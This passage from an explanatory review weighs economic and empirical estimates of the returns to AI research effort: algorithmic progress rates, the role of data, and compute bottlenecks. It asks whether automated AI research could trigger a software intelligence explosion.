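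The size of *r* is less certain. Dividing all research spending by wages treats money spent on equipment as if it had been spent on researchers. But some equipment, especially computers, became much cheaper relative to wages, so the same money bought far more of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort by averaging the growth of every input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose, for illustration, that chip companies spent a fifth of their research budgets on computers whose price relative to wages halved every two years. Total effort would then have grown by about 14 per cent a year instead of 6.8 per cent, and *r* would be about 2.5 instead of 5. It would fall below 1 only if computers took more than about 80 per cent of the budget. The problem is worse in AI research, which spends heavily on computing. Cunningham and colleagues say that no standard price index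 fits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

Borrowed ideas are harder to account for. Chip engineers used physics, chemistry and optics that others had developed and paid for. Bui reports that Bloom and colleagues answer that their measure already includes such inputs, because anything they did not count as effort shows up as research productivity. Leaving these inputs out would exaggerate the decline only if they had grown more slowly than the counted ones.

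That answer supports the finding that research productivity has declined, but it does not make the chip figure a safe guide to an explosion. If outside science produced some of the gains, an *r* of 5 overstates the returns to the chip industry's own research. An industry that suddenly sped up its own research tenfold would not get ideas from outside ten times as fast, so its returns would be lower than the historical figure, at least until AI systems sped up the outside science as well.

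The choice of technologies could bias the estimates in the other direction. Bui points out that the paper studies established fields, and that research productivity might still be rising in new ones. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. AI might be at a similar early stage, though the cancer data also suggest that such a stage ends.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

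Recent work challenges the estimate for the whole economy more directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked firms' research spending to their patents and later growth. The data cover more than four decades and all US businesses with employees outside farming, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Fort and colleagues found that firms now get more patents for a given amount of research than they used to. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

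On this evidence, Bloom and colleagues may have blamed research for a slowdown that had another cause. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. If so, the economy's *r* of 0.3 underestimates the returns to research itself and is a poor basis for predicting that AI progress will fizzle.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Chollet dismisses patent counts as merely reflecting how many people work in a field, but this objection has less force here because Fort and colleagues compare patents with the research that went into them. A more serious worry is that firms may now patent smaller advances. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* looked at high-quality patents separately and found little evidence of a decline common to all firms. But even a constant number of good patents per researcher would not show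 that *r* is above 1, because *r* in Jones's model depends on how much each discovery improves the technology, which patent counts do not measure. The findings also do not affect the chip estimate, which Bloom and colleagues based on transistor counts rather than companies' sales or growth.

If Bloom and colleagues are right about the economy, EIG argues, the obvious remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and AI could supply them in huge numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, these AI researchers might produce plenty of ideas that businesses are slow to turn into growth. But an AI company can use its own discoveries to train its next model without selling them first, so AI research could accelerate even if the effects took years to appear in the rest of the economy.

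## What do measurements of AI software research show about its returns?

The returns to research effort, *r*, were about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. The value for AI software could lie anywhere between the two, so several groups have tried to estimate it from the record of AI research. Most of their central estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, a range that includes the threshold of 1. Changing a single uncertain input can often move an estimate across that threshold.

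### A ratio of two growth rates

Jones's equation offers a way to estimate *r* without knowing λ or β. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, the growth of research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

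Both growth rates are continuously compounded, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles (ln 2, or about 0.69), *r* is about 1.6.

The ratio equals *r* exactly only while progress is steady, and progress may no longer be steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If algorithmic efficiency has accelerated too, the ratio understates *r*. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the true *r* is 1.2. If effort and efficiency then both triple in a year, the ratio is 1, but the growth rate of efficiency is rising by about 12 per cent a year.

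### From chess programs to language models

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Whenever its developers add an improvement, they estimate how much it raises the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. In a 2024 paper summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the program equally. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their central estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

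For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so they began with deliberately vague assumptions about both and updated them using that rate. The central estimates of *r* are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. None of these estimates rules out a value below 1. The 90 per cent range for computer vision, for example, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Erdil and colleagues put more weight on the chess result because its data are much better.

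Ho and Parker Whitfill revisited the question for Epoch AI in 2025 and added language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is again large.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a higher overall figure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the Epoch AI results and add a rough comparison. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat this estimate especially cautiously.

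They then make two upward adjustments. Better training methods multiply the benefit of other improvements, such as better prompts and faster ways of running a model, and this might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures don't include might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year, so for a fixed stock of chips Eth and Davidson cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2. All three adjustments are judgements, and together they affect the estimate more than the differences between most of the measured values do.

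### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers have to measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They collect models with a known training compute, release date and some measure of ability, then estimate how much less compute the newer models need to reach the same ability. The datasets are small because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks rarely stay difficult enough to use for long.

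The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

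Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure of 3.5-fold a year from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, which they say covers every stage of building a model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the study's figure as threefold a year and says it is mostly about pre-training. The two figures are practically the same, but the different descriptions matter because much recent progress has come from post-training, in which developers refine a model with examples, feedback and practice on tasks. Developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

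Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Ho bases this guess on the published estimates, several of which lie between 6 and 20, and says it might change from day to day.

Both common methods of estimating software progress have serious weaknesses. One takes AI models of similar ability and fits a line to the compute they used over time. With few models, the slope can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, a pace that would amount to a 244-million-fold improvement over a year. The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once, so its estimate depends on that model's assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has since argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated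 growth rate much higher or up to nine times lower.

One comparison gives some evidence that progress is fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a much older model, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. According to Ho, the difference implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Developers may have trained newer models specifically to do well on such tests, in which case progress on real work has been slower than this.

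The table shows how *r* changes with the estimates of algorithmic progress and with the growth of research effort.

| Research effort each year | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 3.5-fold | Efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| triples | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| quadruples | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Because *r* compares doublings, replacing a threefold improvement with a tenfold one multiplies *r* by 2.1 rather than 3.3. Ho's full range is still wide enough to support either side. If effort triples every year, a twofold yearly improvement gives an *r* of 0.6 and a fiftyfold one gives 3.6.

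### What counts as research effort?

Counting papers leaves out much of the work in AI research, especially the compute used for experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew threefold a year, so *r* is 0.96. Counting papers had given a value well above 1 for language models.

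The exact weights given to compute and staff make little difference to *r*. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59 per cent of the two combined. If the calculation covers only research staff but includes their shares in the company and a wider set of research costs, compute's share rises to about 75 per cent, but *r* falls only from 0.99 to 0.93. Whether compute counts as effort at all matters much more. *r* is 1.3 when effort is measured by staff alone and 0.85 when it is measured by compute alone.

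Cunningham and colleagues assume, in round numbers, that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. They point out that a company's total staff is a poor guide to its number of researchers, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute AI systems use when they do research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may be growing much faster than it did in 2024. If Ho's tenfold figure reflects a recent speed-up, dividing it by the growth of effort in 2024 would overstate *r*.

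Measures of research effort can also leave out ideas from other fields and institutions. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to earlier work in computer vision. A count of papers on language misses that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff and compute misses academics' contributions. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise *r*. If, for illustration, half of the useful effort came from universities and grew by 30 per cent a year, total effort would roughly double each year, and *r* would be about 1.6 instead of 0.96.

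As with chips, that correction would not necessarily make an explosion more likely, because automating a company's own research would not speed up the outsiders whose ideas it borrows. Ho and Whitfill also think outside ideas may be less useful than they seem, because few academics can test whether a method works at the scale of the largest models.

### Better data or better models?

The estimates of *r* treat algorithmic efficiency as a product of research effort, but the term covers several kinds of progress. If training became ten times as efficient each year, it should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. Some of the gains may have appeared only because training runs kept growing, and more research effort could not make them grow on a fixed stock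 of chips. Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho thinks both were important but is not sure that either can account for gains of this size.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better training data, while allowing that changes in model design had recently begun to matter more. Millidge notes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. A model as large as GPT-4 would also be much worse if its developers had trained it on the kind of data used for GPT-3, even if there had been enough of it. Nobody seems to have trained such a model, so it is easy to credit improvements in data to something else.

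Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter the text heavily and add synthetic data generated by other AI models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a language model called BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to build the next one, as an explosion would require.

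Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested the question directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests.

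Over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient (3.6 doublings), and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (1.9 doublings). The combined improvement was about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold that the two gains would give if they simply multiplied. This is about 1.57-fold a year, also well below the usual estimate of threefold. If this improvement were the whole of AI progress, *r* would be only about 0.4 by the OpenAI measure of effort.

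Patel and Han left out post-training, synthetic data and data from human experts, however, and their models were too small to show some of the benefits of better designs. Small models also benefit unusually strongly from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model may do better with more data of lower average quality. Patel and Han add that much of the work on model design stopped large training runs from failing, which let developers use more compute, and was never meant to save compute.

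A different breakdown, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, casts more doubt on whether the measured trend reflects steady improvement. It describes a large class of optimisations, each suited to a particular kind of chip or size of model. Engineers never finish this work because the set-up keeps changing, but the gain from each optimisation is limited, so the gains cannot keep compounding.

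### What if the data run short?

If better data produced most of the gains, *r* depends on whether researchers can keep improving data. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can extract from it. In their results, recipes alone improved efficiency by 24 per cent a year. If the gains from data stopped and effort kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would grow at only that rate, about half as fast as before. The measured *r* would also fall by about half, for example from 1.5 to about 0.7.

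But automated researchers might be well suited to this kind of work. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the public collections improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, and that the machine-learning researchers who improved them weren't experts in anything else. An AI system could test a filter the same way they do, by training a small model on the filtered text and measuring the result. In that case, data would be a product of research effort, and gains from data would belong in *r*.

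The argument is weaker for skills that web text does not teach. Cindy Wu told Patel that someone must first turn a vague goal into a task with a score that an AI system can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Those measures can show whether a new learning method works, but they do not provide examples of how people do a particular job.

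Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses that problem, including the objection that AI would need millions of examples from every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but would not stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure. They think filtering pre-training text provides a one-time gain, but that developers could keep producing data for post-training, perhaps with AI systems designing the practice tasks. On either view, the past growth of data collections is a poor guide to how fast data could improve in future.

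### Improvements within an AI system's reach

Even a correct estimate of *r* for human researchers might not apply to AI ones. The simple models assume that a dollar of AI research has the same effect whatever it is spent on, but today's systems are much better at some kinds of research than at others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with the apples on a tree. A person can reach every branch, while a robot picks faster and more cheaply but reaches only the lower ones.

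Let *s* be the share of improvements within the AI system's reach. *H* and *M* are the amounts of money spent on human and machine research, and *h* and *m* are the rates at which each finds improvements. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is then

*s* × e<sup>−*hH* − *mM*</sup> + (1 − *s*) × e<sup>−*hH*</sup>

Suppose that 40 per cent of the improvements are within AI's reach, and that a dollar of AI research finds those five times as fast as a dollar of human research. With suitable values for the rates, $10,000 of AI research finds 16 per cent of all the improvements, compared with 10 per cent for human research. But $100,000 of AI research finds 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for human research, and another $100,000 of AI research would find almost nothing more. In this example, it is best to spend about $20,000 on AI first and everything after that on people.

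In this model, progress jumps when a new AI system is released, then slows to the pace people can manage until a better system arrives. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth acceleration. The model also explains why running an AI system twice does not produce twice the progress, even if one run is worth a week of a person's work. In Jones's terms, the returns to human effort stay constant while the returns to a given AI system's effort decline.

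An explosion is still possible, because the improvements that one generation finds can extend the reach of the next. Suppose that a ten-point increase in reach exposes enough new improvements to raise the next system's reach by eight points, and that each later increase is 80 per cent of the one before. The increases then total at most 50 points. If each increase is instead larger than the last, progress accelerates. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current systems, which Cunningham and Shetty do not claim to know.

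Their evidence is strongest for the claim that AI systems quickly run out of improvements they can find. Much of it comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each.

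METR (2026) used the same contest to compare the costs of progress by people and by AI systems. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that a further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then had several AI systems try to improve on the March 2026 record, and calculated the budget above which people would achieve more for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but above about $3,000 people would achieve more than even the best system. METR admits that its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs, but thinks a more efficient one would probably not have raised the best speed reached.

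The result supports the apple-picking model for those systems in the first half of 2026. It is weaker evidence about their successors, which now include GPT-6. The older systems achieved nothing in the same test and the newer ones made real gains, so reach can grow between generations. METR's test also leaves out people and AI systems working together, which could achieve more than either alone.

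METR also observed that since January 2025 the average contribution to the speedrun has produced roughly the same percentage gain and has apparently taken roughly the same amount of work, although METR had expected the work to increase. Taken literally, this would put β near zero and make *r* very large for human researchers. But the evidence consists of the two interviews and a language model's guesses about how long each contribution took. Better AI tools may also have saved contestants time, which would hide any increase in difficulty.

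### Which experiments would help?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and that experiments would now be more useful. One of their proposals is to vary data and algorithms separately to find out how much each contributes. Patel and Han have since done something similar, but only for pre-training and with a tiny fraction of the compute a leading model needs.

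Another proposal is to test whether improvements that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Researchers have run such tests at small scales, but the most important tests require as much compute as a leading company uses to train a model, which outsiders can't afford. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this severely limits who could run them.

Their remaining proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. This would avoid a basic problem with the historical data, which is that staff, compute and algorithms all grew together. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still hoped AI companies would run a similar experiment that randomised both labour and compute. They expected it to be expensive and suggested using AI systems in place of the human researchers. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their research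 managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

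## Could a shortage of computing power hold back automated researchers?

If AI systems took over research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, the company would have far more ideas but little more computing power to test them with. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works. They usually have to train models with and without it and compare the results. Skeptics of a software explosion therefore expect the need for experiments to limit how fast research can go.

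Automation could increase research labour a thousandfold or more while the compute for experiments stayed the same. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person one working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies employ only thousands. The true number of equivalent researchers could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's.

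### How well can thinking replace experiments?

A larger workforce could partly make up for scarce experiments by choosing them better and designing them more carefully. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. It appears in a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *γ*) × *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

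*F* is research effort, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is human or AI research labour. The weight *γ* (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. *F* replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is 0.5, so the labour term becomes 10 and the compute term stays at 1. Their average is 5.5, and squaring it gives about 30 times the original research effort. If σ is 0.5, that exponent is −1, so the labour term falls to 0.01 and the average is 0.505. The reciprocal of the average is 1.98, so research effort doesn't quite double.

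| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a limit, though that limit may be high. With σ at 0.9, 10,000 times the labour raises effort 32-fold, and progress would initially be about eight times as fast even if λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is only 0.6. With σ at 0.5, the same labour and λ would speed up progress by about half.

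In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what explosive growth requires in each case. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and *r* must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If σ is below 1, explosive growth needs a negative β, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

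In the middle case, where σ is 1, *r* would have to exceed 2.4, which is more than most estimates for AI software. This threshold gives labour a weight of about 0.41, because salaries made up about 41 per cent of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and research compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent.

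### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and how a company responds depends on how well compute and researchers can replace each other. When the relative price of compute halves, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

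The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. In the first version of the analysis, *K* is the amount of research compute. The companies responded strongly to cheaper computing, and the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, automated researchers could make up for a shortage of compute fairly easily.

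The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces *K* with the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. If the price of an operation halves but the company's training run grows tenfold, an experiment one-hundredth the size of that run costs five times as much as before. In the data, near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

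Better algorithms would not relieve this second kind of shortage. They make the compute for experiments and for the main training run more effective by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The two versions therefore differ on whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. They had better data for the first, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. The first result also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the new result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where their model rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

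The second result has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

The ratio depends on what counts as an experiment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly shape a public product. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open model. By this definition, experiments used nine times as much compute as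 final training, rather than one-third as much. A constant error of that size would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which depend only on changes in the ratio. But nobody has published a series of such figures going back to 2014. Anthropic has started to report how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and several years of such reports could replace the assumption.

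Epoch AI's estimate also implies that if a company cancelled every final training run and gave the chips to its experimenters, they would have only 11 per cent more compute. Taking chips away from paying customers could free up more, but the company would lose revenue that it uses to buy new chips.

### Getting more from each experiment

Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed and list several ways around a shortage. Researchers could learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller experiments. Software progress could reduce the compute each experiment needs, for instance by making a model of a given size take less computation to run. Automated researchers could also favour methods that need less compute, or look for improvements they can verify without training anything.

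Smaller experiments are the most important of these, because they bear on the assumption that explains the difference between Whitfill and Wu's results. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousand times smaller than the largest training run, they can run a thousand times as many. This advantage doesn't affect the model's results if it stays fixed, since human researchers already have it. But if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, the effective number of experiments would grow along with the workforce. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in labour roughly doubled research effort. If the same researchers also learned to use experiments one-tenth the size, effort would rise 18-fold.

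Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and they cite two studies of scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. But the two studies disagree about how to use extra compute, which makes them less reassuring. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues concluded from experiments that developers should spend most of it on bigger models. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that data should grow as fast as model size, a recipe known as Chinchilla after the model the team built with it.

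*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments. It calculates that at the scale of 2023 models, a developer following the 2020 recipe would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the later recipe. The two recipes work about equally well in the range Kaplan tested, so more experiments of the same size would not easily have exposed the mistake. Extrapolation can therefore work well enough to be useful and still waste most of a training budget. Automated researchers might make such errors less often, but they would need some large experiments to find out whether they had made one.

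### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Gundlach and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where algorithmic progress had come from. The usual estimate, about threefold a year, implies that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small, modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and two more techniques brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

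They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated that, at the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, switching to Transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold, and all the improvements together gave 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla recipe, which both help more at larger scales, accounted for 88 per cent of that total.

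A factor of 3,360 over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, while the small-scale factor of 76 is about 1.5-fold a year. The small-scale rate is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured with a small, fixed amount of compute, even though they attributed most of the gain to data. If the stock of chips were fixed, any gains that depend on training runs getting larger would stop.

The large-scale figures are somewhat uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, and the result is sensitive to the slope of their line for LSTMs. They also concede that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues still consider it proven that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales.

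Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic efficiency *A*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company has more compute. In that case, automated researchers could discover better algorithms that no one had enough chips to use.

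The same paper offers a more optimistic explanation. Companies expected their compute to grow, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on more of it and had little reason to search for methods suited to a fixed amount. AI systems confined to today's chips would have different incentives and might find different improvements, as academic laboratories already do with less compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. Contestants had a strong incentive to improve one small model, and they cut its training time 32-fold in less than two years. That is far faster than the 1.5-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found when they tested mainstream improvements at small scale. Some of the contestants' tricks probably work only in that contest, and a software explosion would need gains in the largest models, where experiments need far more computing power. But the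 result makes it hard to argue that progress at a fixed scale must be slow.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the objection weakens the case for an explosion but expects the effect to be small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, the better model would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company tested its 2026 algorithms with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the old ones might need just 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match the result. On a fixed stock of chips, the gain would then be 2.5-fold.

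Davidson is optimistic because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. If training compute triples in a year, it grows by only about a third in three months, so its growth inflates each comparison only slightly. This reasoning applies to figures that companies calculate internally, but most public estimates of algorithmic progress come from outsiders comparing models over many years of rising compute. Even a modest correction matters when *r* is close to its threshold. Replacing 3.3-fold with 2.5-fold in Davidson's example would cut *r* by about a quarter, for instance from 1.2 to 0.9.

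### Progress with modest training runs

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In December, co-founder Jared Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. About 12,000 chips, each running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could perform that many operations in 100 days. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, expects progress to speed up further as AI systems take on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

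Kaplan's account counts against the idea that better algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, but it is much weaker evidence about experiments. A company that splits its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 would use nine times as much on experiments as on final training, so modest final runs can depend on a very large and growing research programme. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

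Growth in experimental compute makes it harder to measure how much AI itself has sped up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration at the company to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

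Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. This is the case where σ is 1. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast. If Greenblatt's exponents are right, an explosion on fixed chips would need an *r* above 1.8. Tadepalli says the conclusion about Anthropic does not depend on this particular formula. Outsiders can't easily check either side's figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

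### The time it takes to train a model

Even with enough chips, some research takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a company that used each model to help train the next could complete about four runs a year. Fitting ten years of progress into one year would then require two and a half years of progress per run. If efficiency normally triples every year, that is almost a 16-fold gain in efficiency per model.

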